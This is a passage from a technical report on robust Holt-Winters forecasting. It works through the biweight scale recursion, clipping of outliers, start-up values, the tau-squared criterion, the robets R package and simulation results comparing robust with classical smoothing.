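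The constant $c_k$ makes these rises and falls balance at the right place. When the errors are normal and the scale estimate is correct, the average of $\rho$ has to be 1, so that the estimate has no tendency to move. Writing $u = (x/k)^2$, the biweight without its constant is $1-(1-u)^3 = 3u - 3u^2 + u^3$ for $|x| \le k$ and 1 beyond. For a standard normal $x$ and $k = 2$, the average has four parts:

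| Part | Contribution |
|---|---|
| $3u$, within the limits | 0.554 |
| $-3u^2$, within the limits | −0.253 |
| $u^3$, within the limits | 0.052 |
| Probability of lying beyond the limits | 0.046 |
| Total | 0.398 |

The constant must therefore be $1/0.398$, about 2.52. The same calculation for $k = 3$ gives an average of 0.243 and a constant of 4.12, the value Crevits and Croux use. If $c_k$ were 1, the loss could never exceed 1, so no observation could raise the scale and the estimate would shrink towards zero.

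Croux, Gelper and Mahieu (2009), in *Robust Exponential Smoothing of Multivariate Time Series*, set the constant the same way when they filter several series at once. They require the average loss under normal errors to equal the number of series, so the average is 1 for a single series.

The constant is correct only for normal errors. If the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the recursion settles at a scale of about 1.2, below the standard deviation of 1.73. This is not necessarily a fault in a filter, because the rare huge values that raise the standard deviation should not widen the range of plausible observations.

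### One normal observation and one outlier

Suppose the level is 50 and the scale estimate is 1, with $\alpha = 0.3$, $k = 2$, $\lambda_\sigma = 0.2$ and no trend or season. The table shows what happens if the next observation is 51, an ordinary value, or 70, an outlier 20 scale units above the forecast.

| Step | Observation 51 | Observation 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 50 | 50 |
| Error | 1 | 20 |
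| Biweight loss | 1.46 | 2.52 |
| New squared scale | $0.2 \times 1.46 + 0.8 = 1.09$ | $0.2 \times 2.52 + 0.8 = 1.304$ |
| New scale | 1.045 | 1.142 |
| Error in new scale units | 0.96 | 17.5 |
| After clipping at 2 | 0.96 | 2 |
| Cleaned observation | 51 | 52.28 |
| New level, robust | 50.30 | 50.69 |
| New level, ordinary | 50.30 | 56.00 |

The filter leaves the normal observation unchanged, so both methods give the same level. The outlier moves the ordinary level by 6 and the robust level by about 0.69. An observation of 700 would move the ordinary level by 195 and the robust level by the same 0.69.

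If the next observation is 50, the ordinary level falls to 54.2, still 4.2 too high. The robust level falls to 50.48, and the scale estimate drops from 1.142 to about 1.10.

The same clipping works with trend and season. Take the earlier January example, with level 100, trend 2, a January value of −12 and a forecast of 90, and suppose that the scale estimate is 5. The true observation is 100, but someone drops the decimal point from "100.0" and enters 1000. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = \gamma = 0.1$ and the same filter settings, the components become:

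| Component | True value 100, either method | Typing error 1000, ordinary | Typing error 1000, RHW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 104 | 284 | 104.28 |
| Trend | 2.2 | 20.2 | 2.23 |
| January value | −11.2 | 60.8 | −11.09 |

The cleaned observation, 101.4, is close to the true one partly by luck. The filter uses only the sign of a clipped error, so it would still have produced 101.4 if the true value had been 88.

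### Why the scale needs a bounded loss

RHW updates the scale before it clips, so an outlier widens the range it is clipped to. The biweight loss limits this effect. It cannot exceed 2.52, so one observation can raise the squared scale by at most 30.4% and the scale by 14%. Without that rise, the level in the example would have moved by $0.3 \times 2 = 0.60$ instead of 0.69.

The outlier would do much more damage if the scale recursion used the squared error, which is an unbounded loss. The outlier of 20 would give a squared scale of $0.2 \times 400 + 0.8 = 80.8$ and a scale of 9.0. The filter would then clip the error only to 18, and the level would move by 5.4, almost as far as with no filter. At least 89% of any outlier would get through, however large, because the limit $k\hat\sigma_t$ would always be at least $2\sqrt{0.2}\,|r_t|$.

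Cipra's 1992 method uses absolute errors instead:

$$\hat\sigma_t = 1.25\,\lambda_\sigma |r_t| + (1-\lambda_\sigma)\,\hat\sigma_{t-1}$$

The factor 1.25 makes this scale estimate correct for normal errors, whose average absolute size is 0.8 standard deviations. The outlier would raise the scale to 5.8 and the clipping limit to 11.6, so the level would move by 3.5. Gelper and colleagues include a version of their method with this non-robust scale in their simulations, to separate the effect of the scale estimate from that of the clipping.

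A filter can also clip first and update the scale afterwards. *Robust Factorization of Real-world Tensor Streams with Patterns, Missing Values, and Outliers* (Lee and Shin, 2021) uses this order in a method for large collections of related series, such as taxi trips between city districts, because extremely large outliers could contaminate the scale if it were updated first. With a bounded loss, though, the contamination is small. At these settings, the limit is 2 old scale units if the filter clips first and 2.28 if it updates the scale first.

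The difference matters more for clean data. If the errors are normal and the scale estimate is correct, 4.6% of observations lie more than 2 scale units from the forecast, but only 2.2% lie more than 2.28 away. Updating first therefore roughly halves the number of good observations that the filter clips. The remaining clips usually do little harm. For example, clipping an error of 2.5 scale units to 2.28 changes the level by only 0.07 scale units at $\alpha = 0.3$.

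### Clipping or rejecting

A filter could also ignore a surprising observation and leave the level unchanged. Statisticians call this trimming, while clipping is a form of Winsorizing. Both are equivalent to ordinary smoothing with a smaller $\alpha$ for that observation. Clipping multiplies $\alpha$ by $k\hat\sigma_t/|r_t|$, which is 0.114 in the example, so the effective $\alpha$ drops from 0.3 to 0.034. Trimming reduces it to zero.

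Rejection suits an observation that contains no information about the level, such as a typing error. If a forecaster knows which observations these are, treating them as missing is the best policy, and Shankar and colleagues use a method with that knowledge as the benchmark for their own. A filter, however, can identify them only by the size of the forecast error. Clipping makes the weaker assumption that a surprising observation still indicates which way the level may have moved, although its size cannot be trusted.

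In *Robust time series models with trend and seasonal components*, Caivano, Harvey and Luati (2015) link the two responses to the shape of the error distribution. In their models, the update is proportional to the score, the rate at which the log-probability of the observation changes as the level changes. When the errors are normal, the score is proportional to the error, which gives ordinary smoothing.

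If the tails of the distribution fall off exponentially, the score levels off at a constant. Raising the level by a small amount then makes a far-away high observation more likely by the same factor, whether it is 5 or 50 units away. The exact match for Huber's function is a distribution with a normal centre and double-exponential tails, which RDocumentation lists as Huber's least favourable distribution. If the tails are fatter, the score falls back towards zero. For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and unit scale, it is

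$$\frac{4x}{3 + x^2}$$

The response is 1 at an error of 1, 0.71 at 5 and 0.20 at 20. Raising the level slightly would hardly make an error of 20 more likely, so such an error gives almost no information about the level. The response is a soft form of rejection because it falls gradually for large errors instead of dropping suddenly to zero.

A rule that rejects every error above 2 scale units creates a jump at that limit. At $\alpha = 0.3$, an error of 1.99 moves the level by 0.597, while an error of 2.01 does not move it at all. A slightly different scale estimate could therefore change whether the rule rejects an observation. Clipping has no such jump, because errors just above and just below the limit produce nearly the same cleaned observation.

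Rejection also depends more than clipping does on the current forecast being right. In the five-point example, the biweight loss has a second, higher minimum at 90, where that value fits perfectly and all the others count as outliers. A search that starts near 90 would stay there. The Huber loss has only one minimum because, as Koller and Mächler note, a pull that never decreases gives a convex loss. This is an important reason to prefer clipping in a recursive filter, whose forecasts can be wrong after a real change in level.

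Clipping still leaves forecasts biased when outliers mostly lie on one side, because each outlier moves the level by the full limit. In the earlier case, where 5% of observations were 20 scale units too high, ordinary forecasts were 1 unit too high on average. Clipped forecasts are about 0.12 units too high if the true level is constant and the scale estimate stays near its proper value. Rejecting every outlier and nothing else would remove the bias.

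In some applications, the part of a spike that clipping keeps is useful. *Comparison of RFI Mitigation Strategies for Dispersed Pulse Detection* (2012) describes a filter of this kind for radio astronomy, where interference and the brief pulses astronomers look for both appear as sudden high values. The filter standardises each value using the mean and standard deviation estimated one period earlier, then clips it. This reduces the interference in individual measurements but keeps a substantial part of a real pulse, and astronomers can then combine the parts it keeps across many radio frequencies.

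### The classical method as a special case

If $k$ goes to infinity, no error is large enough to clip. The Huber function then returns every error unchanged, the scale cancels out of step 6 and $y_t^* = y_t$, so the recursions are those of classical Holt-Winters. The scale recursion becomes classical too. For large $k$, the constant $c_k$ approaches $k^2/3$ and the biweight loss approaches

$$\frac{k^2}{3}\cdot\frac{3x^2}{k^2} = x^2$$

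which gives the usual running variance.

When the filter clips nothing, RHW and classical Holt-Winters give the same forecasts if they use the same starting values and smoothing parameters. By default their forecasts can still differ, because RHW estimates both robustly.

With the same starting values and parameters, a filter with finite $k$ gives the same forecasts as the classical method until the first error that exceeds the limit. The observations where $y_t^* \ne y_t$ are the ones the filter changed. The *robets* package for R, which implements the version of Crevits and Croux, can mark these points on a plot of the series. Croux and colleagues also suggest using the cleaned series as input for other models. They clean monthly US housing data this way before fitting a vector autoregression, a model that forecasts several series from each other's past.

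### Errors that grow with the level

The additive filter uses one scale for the whole series, which is a poor assumption when the noise is proportional to the size of the observations. A shop may sell 1,000 units in December, give or take 50, and 100 in July, give or take 5. Crevits and Croux handle such series with a multiplicative error model, which for simple smoothing is

$$y_t = l_{t-1}(1 + \varepsilon_t), \qquad l_t = l_{t-1}(1 + \alpha\varepsilon_t)$$

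The filter then works with the relative error:

$$e_t = \frac{y_t - \hat y_{t|t-1}}{\hat y_{t|t-1}}$$

The scale $\hat\sigma_t$ now measures the usual size of relative errors, and the recursion is otherwise the same:

$$\hat\sigma_t^2 = \lambda_\sigma\, \rho\!\left(\frac{e_t}{\hat\sigma_{t-1}}\right)\hat\sigma_{t-1}^2 + (1-\lambda_\sigma)\,\hat\sigma_{t-1}^2$$

The cleaned observation is the forecast times one plus the clipped relative error:

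$$y_t^* = \hat y_{t|t-1}\left(1 + \hat\sigma_t\,\psi\!\left(\frac{e_t}{\hat\sigma_t}\right)\right)$$

Suppose July's forecast is 100 and the shop records 250. Crevits and Croux set $k = 3$ and $\lambda_\sigma = 0.1$. With an additive scale of 50, typical of December, the error of 150 is 3 times the old scale. The scale rises to 57.3, the limit on the error becomes 172, and the filter accepts the 250 unchanged. With a relative scale of 5%, the same error is 30 times the old scale. The relative scale rises to 5.73%, and the filter reduces the observation to $100 \times (1 + 3 \times 0.0573) = 117.2$. For a December forecast of 1,000 at the same relative scale, the upper limit would be 1,172.

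Crevits and Croux use this version only for strictly positive series whose errors grow in proportion to their values. It divides by the forecast, so it is unsuitable for series that come close to zero, where a small absolute error can be a huge relative one. The first letter of the model code in *robets* sets the error type: A for additive, M for multiplicative, or Z for automatic selection.

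## What has to be chosen before the filter can run?

Before the filter can process its first observation, it needs a starting level, trend, scale and set of seasonal values, as well as values for $k$, $\lambda_\sigma$ and the smoothing parameters. The two published recipes use the same methods for most of these but different settings.

| Choice | Gelper and colleagues | Crevits and Croux |
|---|---|---|
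| Start-up period without a season | 10 observations | 10 observations |
| Start-up period with a season | 3 cycles | 5 cycles |
| Clipping constant $k$, with its $c_k$ | 2, with 2.52 | 3, with 4.12 |
| Scale smoothing parameter $\lambda_\sigma$ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Search for $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ | Grid | Numerical optimiser |

### Starting level and trend

For simple smoothing, both recipes can start from a median, where the classical method takes a mean. For a series with a trend, both replace the least-squares line with a repeated-median line, which Siegel proposed in 1982. For each point, the method computes the slopes of the lines joining it to every other point and takes their median. The median of those medians is the trend, and a last median gives the intercept:

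$$\hat b = \underset{i}{\text{med}}\ \underset{j\ne i}{\text{med}}\ \frac{y_i - y_j}{i-j}, \qquad \hat a = \underset{i}{\text{med}}\,(y_i - \hat b\, i)$$

The seven made-up observations below follow the line $50 + 2t$ with a little noise, except for an outlier at time 6.

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 52 | 55 | 55 | 59 | 60 | 92 | 63 |
| Median slope to the other points | 2.17 | 1.83 | 2.25 | 2.17 | 1.83 | 10.79 | 1.55 |
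| Observation minus $2.17t$ | 49.8 | 50.7 | 48.5 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 79.0 | 47.8 |

The outlier affects only one of the six slopes at each good point, so the median slopes at those points stay close to 2. The outlier's median slope is 10.79, but that is only one of the seven values in the second median. The trend is 2.17 and the intercept is 49.8.

| Start from | Level at time 7 | Trend | Forecast for time 8 | Forecast for time 17 |
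|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying line | 64.0 | 2.00 | 66.0 | 84.0 |
| Repeated median | 65.0 | 2.17 | 67.2 | 86.7 |
| Least squares | 74.3 | 4.00 | 78.3 | 114.3 |

With ten start-up points, the repeated-median line withstands up to four outliers, wherever they lie. It is less precise than least squares when the data are clean and normally distributed.

The recipes also differ in where the recursions begin. Gelper and colleagues start the level at the line's value at the end of the start-up period, $\hat a + \hat b m$ for a period of $m$ observations, and run the filter from the next observation. Crevits and Croux start the level at the intercept, at time 0, and run the filter over the start-up data as well. Their version filters every observation but uses the early ones twice, to fit the line and to run the filter, so the first forecast errors tend to be smaller than genuine forecast errors.

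Cipra and Hanzák (2011), in *Exponential Smoothing for Time Series with Outliers*, use the same medians in their robust smoothing method. They suggest ten start-up observations and consider this number less important than the other settings, especially for long series.

### Starting seasonal values

After fitting the line, both recipes compute how far each start-up observation lies from it. The starting value for January is the median of the January deviations, and likewise for the other months. With three cycles, one outlier per month does little harm. For example, deviations of −12, −11 and 30 have a median of −11 and a mean of 2.3. But if a promotion falls in January in two of the three years, the deviations might be −12, 28 and 30, which have a median of 28. Five cycles tolerate two outliers per month.

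If 5% of observations are outliers at random, all on the same side, the chance that at least one of the twelve monthly medians is bad is 8% with three cycles and 1.4% with five. Medians of five are also more precise on clean data, with a standard error of 0.54 noise standard deviations against 0.67 for medians of three. Precision matters because an error in a starting value fades by only a few percent a year, as does the excess that an outlier leaves in a seasonal component.

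Five start-up cycles use sixty months of data. Crevits and Croux tested their method on the 3,003 series of the M3 competition, a standard benchmark for forecasting methods, where the median length is 69 observations. They hold back the last 18 months of each monthly series for testing, so a monthly series of median length has 51 left, less than five full cycles. Gelper and colleagues had 84 months of the telephone series before their forecasts. Three start-up cycles left 48 months for choosing the smoothing parameters, and five would have left 24.

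One straight line and one seasonal pattern must also fit the whole start-up period, which is less likely to hold over five years than over three. Three cycles are better for a short or changing monthly series, and five for a long one with frequent promotions.

### Starting scale

The starting scale is the median absolute deviation (MAD) of the start-up observations from the fitted line, including the seasonal values if there are any:

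$$\hat\sigma_0 = 1.4826 \times \text{med}\,|y_t - \hat y_t|$$

For normal noise, the factor makes the result equal the standard deviation on average in large samples. In the seven-point example, the absolute deviations from the repeated-median line are 0, 0.8, 1.3, 0.5, 0.7, 29.2 and 2.0. Their median is 0.83, so the starting scale is 1.24. The residual standard deviation around the least-squares line is 11.5, and a filter that started from it would accept errors of up to 23 at $k = 2$.

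Two of the published formulas for this step can cause errors if coded as printed. Gelper and colleagues define the MAD without the factor 1.4826, which would make the starting scale a third too small. For multiplicative seasonality, Crevits and Croux print the fitted value as $(\hat l_0 - \hat b_0 t)/s$, but their forecasting equation requires $(\hat l_0 + \hat b_0 t)\,s$.

With ten observations, the MAD estimates the scale only roughly, with a standard error of about 37% of the true value, against 22% for the standard deviation. A starting scale that is much too low can do lasting harm (calculated in a later section). Crevits, Bergmeir and Hyndman (2018), in *Forecasting Time Series with Robust Exponential Smoothing*, the manual of the *robets* package, still advise against letting the optimiser choose the starting scale. Croux, Gelper and Fried, in *Computational aspects of robust Holt-Winters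 smoothing based on M-estimation*, found that robust starting values and scale estimates further improved forecasts in a related robust method.

### The clipping constant

The usual way to choose $k$ is to decide what share of good observations the filter may clip by mistake. If the errors are normal and the scale is correct, the normal distribution gives the $k$ for that share.

| $k$ | Used by | Good observations beyond the limit | Expected number in ten years of monthly data |
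|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | Cipra in 1992 | 10% | 12 |
| 1.96 | Cipra and Hanzák | 5% | 6 |
| 2 | Gelper and colleagues | 4.6% | 5.5 |
| 3 | Crevits and Croux | 0.27% | 0.3 |

Crevits and Croux give the share for $k = 3$ as 0.03%, which is a mistake. The filter clips fewer observations than the table shows because it updates the scale before clipping. At their settings, it clips an error only if the error exceeds 3.44 times the old scale, as 0.06% of normally distributed errors do.

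A larger $k$ lets more of each outlier through. At $\alpha = 0.3$, an extreme outlier moves the level by 1.03 old scale units with the settings of Crevits and Croux ($k = 3$), compared with the 0.69 calculated earlier for Gelper and colleagues ($k = 2$). The bias from 5% one-sided outliers grows from about 0.12 units to 0.18. So $k = 2$ suits a series with known, frequent outliers, while $k = 3$ is a more natural default for a program that forecasts thousands of mostly clean series without supervision.

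Clipping also slows the response to ordinary movements. If the level shifts by a small amount, the average clipped error shifts by only $1-p$ times that amount, where $p$ is the share of good observations that the filter clips. This is why Cipra and Hanzák say that higher smoothing constants can compensate for a higher $p$. Raising $p$ from 5% to 20% requires an $\alpha$ about 19% larger to keep the same response to small shifts.

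The constant $c_k$ has to change with $k$. If a programmer raises $k$ from 2 to 3 but leaves $c_k$ at 2.52, the average biweight loss at the correct scale is below 1, so the scale estimate falls until the average is 1 again. The estimate settles at two thirds of the correct scale, where 3 scale units equal 2 true standard deviations, so the filter then clips exactly where it would have with $k = 2$.

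The *robets* manual also advises against choosing $k$ by optimisation. It gives no reason, but a typical series has only two or three outliers, which contain very little information about the best $k$.

### The scale smoothing parameter

Cipra and Hanzák recommend choosing $\lambda_\sigma$ according to how quickly, if at all, the size of the forecast errors changes. A large value follows changes faster, and a small one gives a steadier estimate.

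The biweight loss makes the scale estimate slower than $\lambda_\sigma$ suggests. Suppose the squared scale is too large by a small fraction $\delta$. With squared loss, the average loss would fall below 1 by $\delta$. With the biweight it falls by only $g\delta$, where

$$g = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\left[x\rho'(x)\right]$$

for a standard normal $x$. This is 0.51 at $k = 2$ and 0.71 at $k = 3$. Each observation therefore shrinks the mistake by a factor of about $1 - g\lambda_\sigma$. The random variation of the loss also keeps the estimate moving around its proper value. In the long run, the variance of $\delta$ is about

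$$\frac{\lambda_\sigma^2 V}{1-(1-g\lambda_\sigma)^2}$$

where $V$, the variance of $\rho(x)$, is 0.76 at $k = 2$ and 1.14 at $k = 3$. The typical error of the scale itself is half the square root of this.

| $k$ | $\lambda_\sigma$ | Observations until a small mistake halves | Typical error of the scale | Rise in the scale after one extreme outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 6 | 20% | 14% |
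| 2 | 0.05 | 27 | 10% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 9 | 14% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 19 | 10% | 8% |

The two published settings react almost equally to one outlier, because the larger $c_k$ of Crevits and Croux offsets their smaller $\lambda_\sigma$. If the noise is stable in size, $\lambda_\sigma = 0.05$ gives a clearly better scale estimate. With monthly data, however, it takes about two years to correct half of a small error in the scale, so it needs a good starting value.

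Neither recipe estimates $\lambda_\sigma$ from the data. Cipra and Hanzák also consider a scale recursion that uses the square of the clipped error instead of the biweight loss, and they compare this recursion with a standard model of changing volatility. It has no correcting constant, and with normal errors and a limit of 1.96 the scale estimate settles about 6% too low.

### Smoothing parameters and the tau-squared scale

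Both recipes search for $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on the past data, as the classical method does, but they replace the MSFE with the tau-squared scale of the one-step forecast errors:

$$\tau^2 = \frac{s^2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho\!\left(\frac{r_t}{s}\right), \qquad s = 1.48 \times \text{med}\,|r_t|$$

The first step finds a rough scale $s$ from the median error. The second averages the biweight loss of all errors measured in units of $s$, so one huge error counts no more than $c_k$. The formula uses the raw errors $r_t$ because clipped errors would look small whenever the filter's scale was too small. According to Gelper and colleagues, the measure is highly robust and almost as efficient as the standard deviation.

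The next example compares two candidate values of $\alpha$ for simple smoothing with a starting level of 50. Sales rise slowly, and a stock shortage cuts the last value to 30. With a starting scale of 3 and $k = 2$, the filter clips nothing before the last observation, so RHW and ordinary smoothing produce the same errors.

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | MSFE | $\tau^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
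| Observation | 51 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 56 | 55 | 58 | 30 | | |
| Error at $\alpha = 0.2$ | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 4.9 | −24.1 | 81.7 | 22.6 |
| Error at $\alpha = 0.6$ | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | −0.1 | 3.0 | −26.8 | 93.6 | 9.5 |

The MSFE is lower at $\alpha = 0.2$, although the forecasts at $\alpha = 0.6$ are at least as good at every time before the shortage. The slower forecast has fallen behind the rising sales, so it happens to be nearer to 30 when the shortage comes. The resulting reduction in squared error outweighs the differences at the other seven observations. The tau-squared scale gives the outlier the same loss of 2.52 in both rows, and the scale is lower at $\alpha = 0.6$.

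A grid search is simple and always tests a point near any good region, but the number of filter runs grows quickly as parameters are added. Steps of 0.1 require 121 runs for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and 1,331 with $\gamma$. Gelper and colleagues avoided the larger search in their seasonal example by fixing $\gamma$ at 0.1.

Crevits and Croux minimise the criterion with the Nelder-Mead optimiser in R, which compares a few parameter combinations and repeatedly replaces the worst one. It needs no derivatives, which suits a criterion that contains a median, but it can stop at a local minimum. Outliers cannot distort its starting point, because that point does not depend on the data.

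### Choosing among fifteen models

Crevits and Croux also select the model's form automatically. The error can be additive or multiplicative, the trend absent, full or damped, and the seasonal pattern absent, additive or multiplicative, which gives eighteen combinations. They leave out the three that combine additive errors with multiplicative seasons, because the framework they build on has no prediction intervals for those.

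A more flexible model nearly always fits the past better, so the comparison needs a penalty for extra parameters. They use a robust version of the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc) and select the model with the lowest value:

$$\text{robAICc} = -2\,\text{roblik} + \frac{2pT}{T-p-1}$$

Here $p$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of observations. For additive errors, the robust likelihood is the usual normal log-likelihood, up to a constant, with the tau-squared scale in place of the mean squared error:

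$$\text{roblik} = -\frac{T}{2}\log\tau^2$$

With 40 observations, going from one parameter to four raises the penalty from 2.1 to 9.1, so the larger model must reduce $\tau^2$ by at least 16% to be selected. Under the ordinary criterion, a single outlier can change the squared errors by more than that and so determine which model is selected.

Multiplicative errors cause a problem. Their likelihood has a second term, because the noise is proportional to the forecast:

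$$-\frac{T}{2}\log\tau^2(e_1,\dots,e_T) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log|\hat y_{t|t-1}|$$

Suppose some parameter values make one forecast equal to a tiny number $d$. The second term then contributes $-\log d$, which grows without limit as $d$ approaches zero. In the ordinary likelihood, the relative error at that point also becomes enormous, so the first term behaves like $T\log d$ and the sum, $(T-1)\log d$, goes to minus infinity. In the robust likelihood, the tau-squared scale limits the effect of that error, so nothing offsets $-\log d$. The optimiser can therefore make the robust likelihood arbitrarily large by choosing parameters that push a single forecast towards zero.

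Crevits and Croux therefore drop the second term when they estimate the parameters and minimise only the tau-squared scale of the relative errors. They keep the full expression in their information criterion.

Dropping the term biases forecasts upwards, because dividing by a larger forecast makes the relative error smaller. The constant forecast that minimizes the squared relative error is $\mu(1+v^2)$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $v$ is the standard deviation divided by the mean. This is 0.25% too high when $v$ is 5% and 9% too high when $v$ is 30%. The full likelihood removes this bias exactly. The effect should usually be smaller in a smoothing model, because the level keeps following the data whatever parameters the search selects.

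### Software

The *robets* package is a robust version of *ets*, the automatic exponential smoothing function in the R package *forecast*. The command `robets(y)` fits all the models and returns the one with the lowest robust AICc. Passing the result to `forecast` gives forecasts for two seasonal cycles, or for ten periods if there is no season, with 80% and 95% prediction intervals.

By default the package uses $k = 3$, the robust likelihood and the robust starting values. It does not optimise the starting values further, whereas *ets* treats them as extra unknowns. A monthly model with a trend has thirteen starting values: the level, the trend and eleven free seasonal values. The user can fix any smoothing parameter, restrict the search to additive models or switch back to the ordinary likelihood.

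Crevits and Croux timed both functions on 100 simulated series of each length.

| Length of series | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ets*, milliseconds | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| *robets*, milliseconds | 9 | 12 | 20 | 20 | 51 |

The robust function takes about twice as long as the non-robust one, and nearly three times as long for series of length 200. At these speeds, 100,000 series of length 100 would take about 33 minutes instead of 15, so computing time is rarely a reason to avoid it.

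Maintenance is a bigger concern. The manual for version 1.4 dates from March 2018, and there is no sign of a later version. CRAN, the main repository for R packages, has archived *robets*, so the standard installation command no longer finds it. CRAN (2023) also removed *sutteForecastR* in February 2023 because it depended on *robets*. The source code is on GitHub, and *RubenCrevits/robets* (2019) gives the command for installing it. A company relying on *robets* in 2026 should expect to maintain its own copy.

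Two related R packages, *robfilter* and *tsrobprep*, do not provide the Holt-Winters filter. According to R-universe (2025), *robfilter*, which had a release in November 2025, fits repeated medians in moving time windows and includes a filter that replaces outliers and detects shifts. According to R-universe's *Package 'tsrobprep'*, that package fills gaps in a series, detects and removes outliers, and then fills the gaps this leaves. *tsrobprep* prepares a stored series for modelling and does not update a forecast with each new observation.

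Writing the filter from scratch is also practical, since each update takes only a few lines of code. Some components already exist, such as the repeated-median function in *R/RepeatedMedian.R*. Gelper and colleagues' constant of 2.52 does not apply to the tau-squared function in the *robustbase* package, because that function uses a squared error cut off at a fixed limit instead of their biweight, as RDocumentation shows.

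## Does pre-filtering forecast better, on simulated and on real series?

On simulated series with outliers, pre-filtering cuts the mean squared forecast error by 46% to 93%, depending on the series and the outliers. On clean simulated series, it raises the error by a few percent. But on 3,003 real series, the robust method had the larger average error, which is surprising given the simulation results.

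### Simulated series with outliers

Gelper and colleagues compared forecasts on the simulated series described earlier, 1,000 for each type of noise. Each series has 105 observations, and its level and trend take random steps of standard deviation 0.1. Each method ran on the first 100 observations and then forecast observations 101 and 105. The forecast period had no outliers, because nobody can predict them. The table gives the one-step MSFE for three of the four types of noise, leaving out heavy-tailed noise, which has separate problems.

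| Method | Clean | 5% symmetric outliers | 5% one-sided outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Holt | 1.76 | 7.00 | 32.26 |
| 2-sigma rule, then classical Holt | 1.84 | 2.43 | 10.34 |
| RHW with an unbounded scale | 1.83 | 2.65 | 16.96 |
| RHW | 1.86 | 2.10 | 2.21 |

RHW was the best method in both settings with outliers, ahead of Cipra's weighted-regression method (3.92 and 29.85). The ranking was similar for forecasts five steps ahead.

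For this model, the lowest MSFE any method can reach on clean data is the noise variance divided by $1-\alpha$ at the best $\alpha$, which is 0.37. This minimum is about 1.59. On clean data, the classical method's MSFE was 0.17 above the minimum and RHW's was 0.27 above it. With outliers in the history, RHW's MSFE was only 0.5 to 0.6 above the minimum.

The difference of 0.10 on clean data is not large compared with the sampling error. The paper gives standard errors below 0.05, but the MSFE of 1,000 normal forecast errors has a standard error of about 4.5% of its value, or 0.08 here. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this if all methods forecast the same simulated series.

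Leaving outliers out of the forecast period is reasonable, but it overstates the relative gain a forecaster would see. If the symmetric outliers continued at the same rate, they would add 19.95 to the MSFE of every method. The MSFE would then be 26.95 for the classical method and 22.05 for RHW, so RHW would reduce it by 18% instead of 70%.

### Why the two simpler filters did worse

The version with an unbounded scale clips like RHW but uses Cipra's absolute-error scale. Its typical errors were about as small as those of RHW. With one-sided outliers, the tau-squared scale of its forecast errors was 2.03, against 1.92 for RHW. But its MSFE was nearly eight times as large, so a few of its forecasts must have been very bad. Two outliers in a row can cause this. In the earlier example, the first outlier of 20 raises the clipping limit to 11.6 and the level by 3.5. If a second outlier of the same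 size follows immediately, its error is 16.5, the limit rises to 17.5, and the filter leaves it unchanged.

The 2-sigma rule is a standard cleaning method. For each new observation, it fits a least-squares line to the 20 most recent values, including the new one. If the new value lies more than two residual standard deviations from the line, the rule replaces it with the fitted value. Classical Holt smoothing then runs on the cleaned series.

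The rule fits its line to a window that includes the new value, so an outlier pulls the line toward itself. The last point of a 20-point window has a weight of 0.19 in its own fitted value, so the rule replaces an outlier of 20 with a value that is still 3.7 too high. Earlier outliers in the window also inflate the residual standard deviation. With two earlier outliers of the same size and sign, the new one lies almost exactly at the two-sigma limit, and with three it is usually not flagged. At 5% contamination, about a quarter of outliers have at least two others among the previous 19 observations.

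### The same test with fixed parameters

Cipra and Hanzák repeated the experiment with 100,000 series per setting instead of 1,000. They fixed the smoothing parameters at values that suit the classical method on clean data and gave every method the same robust starting values, so their comparison isolates the effect of clipping. The table shows their version with the biweight scale, which for Holt's method is nearly the same algorithm as RHW.

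| Series and method | Clean | Symmetric outliers | One-sided outliers | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering level, classical | 1.097 | 2.100 | 3.044 | 3.065 |
| Wandering level, clipped | 1.097 | 1.126 | 1.146 | 3.004 |
| Wandering level and trend, classical | 1.604 | 9.646 | 10.310 | 4.325 |
| Wandering level and trend, clipped | 1.617 | 1.808 | 1.883 | 3.786 |

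Clipping raised forecast error by less than 1% on clean data, compared with about 6% in the study by Gelper and colleagues. Most of that 6% probably came from choosing the parameters and starting values robustly, which is less efficient on clean data. Replacing the biweight scale with one that averages the squares of clipped errors changed the results by less than 1%.

The classical results agree with theory. For Holt's method on these series, the expected one-step MSFE has four parts:

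$$\text{MSFE} = v + GV + S + b^2$$

Here $v$ is the noise variance of the observation being forecast, $V$ the noise variance of the past observations, $b$ the bias, and

$$G = \frac{2\alpha + 2\beta + \alpha\beta}{4 - 2\alpha - \alpha\beta}, \qquad S = \frac{0.01\,(2-\alpha+2\alpha\beta)}{\alpha^2\beta\,(4-2\alpha-\alpha\beta)}$$

$GV$ is old noise carried into the forecast, and $S$ comes from movements of the level and trend that the method has not yet followed. Cipra and Hanzák used $\alpha = 0.4375$ and $\beta = 0.143$, which give $G = 0.40$ and $S = 0.20$. One-sided outliers raise $V$ to 20 and cause a bias of 1, so the expected MSFE is $1 + 8 + 0.2 + 1 = 10.2$. For symmetric outliers, the formula gives 9.6. Both results are close to the simulated values.

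The formula also shows that the classical method could not have matched clipping with other parameters. With symmetric outliers, its lowest MSFE over all $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is about 5.9, more than three times the MSFE with clipping.

The classical MSFE of 32.26 that Gelper and colleagues report for one-sided outliers is harder to explain. At the average parameters selected in that setting, $\alpha = 0.14$ and $\beta = 0.12$, the formula gives about 7. The difference probably comes from a minority of series in which the parameter search chose a $\beta$ at or near zero. The method then keeps its starting trend almost unchanged while the true trend wanders by about 0.9 over 90 steps. An outlier in the start-up period makes this worse, because the classical method fits its starting line by least squares. An outlier of 20 at the end of ten start-up points changes the slope by 1.1. The fifteen-fold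 advantage of RHW thus includes the damage from bad parameters and starting values, and it falls to about five-fold when those are held fixed.

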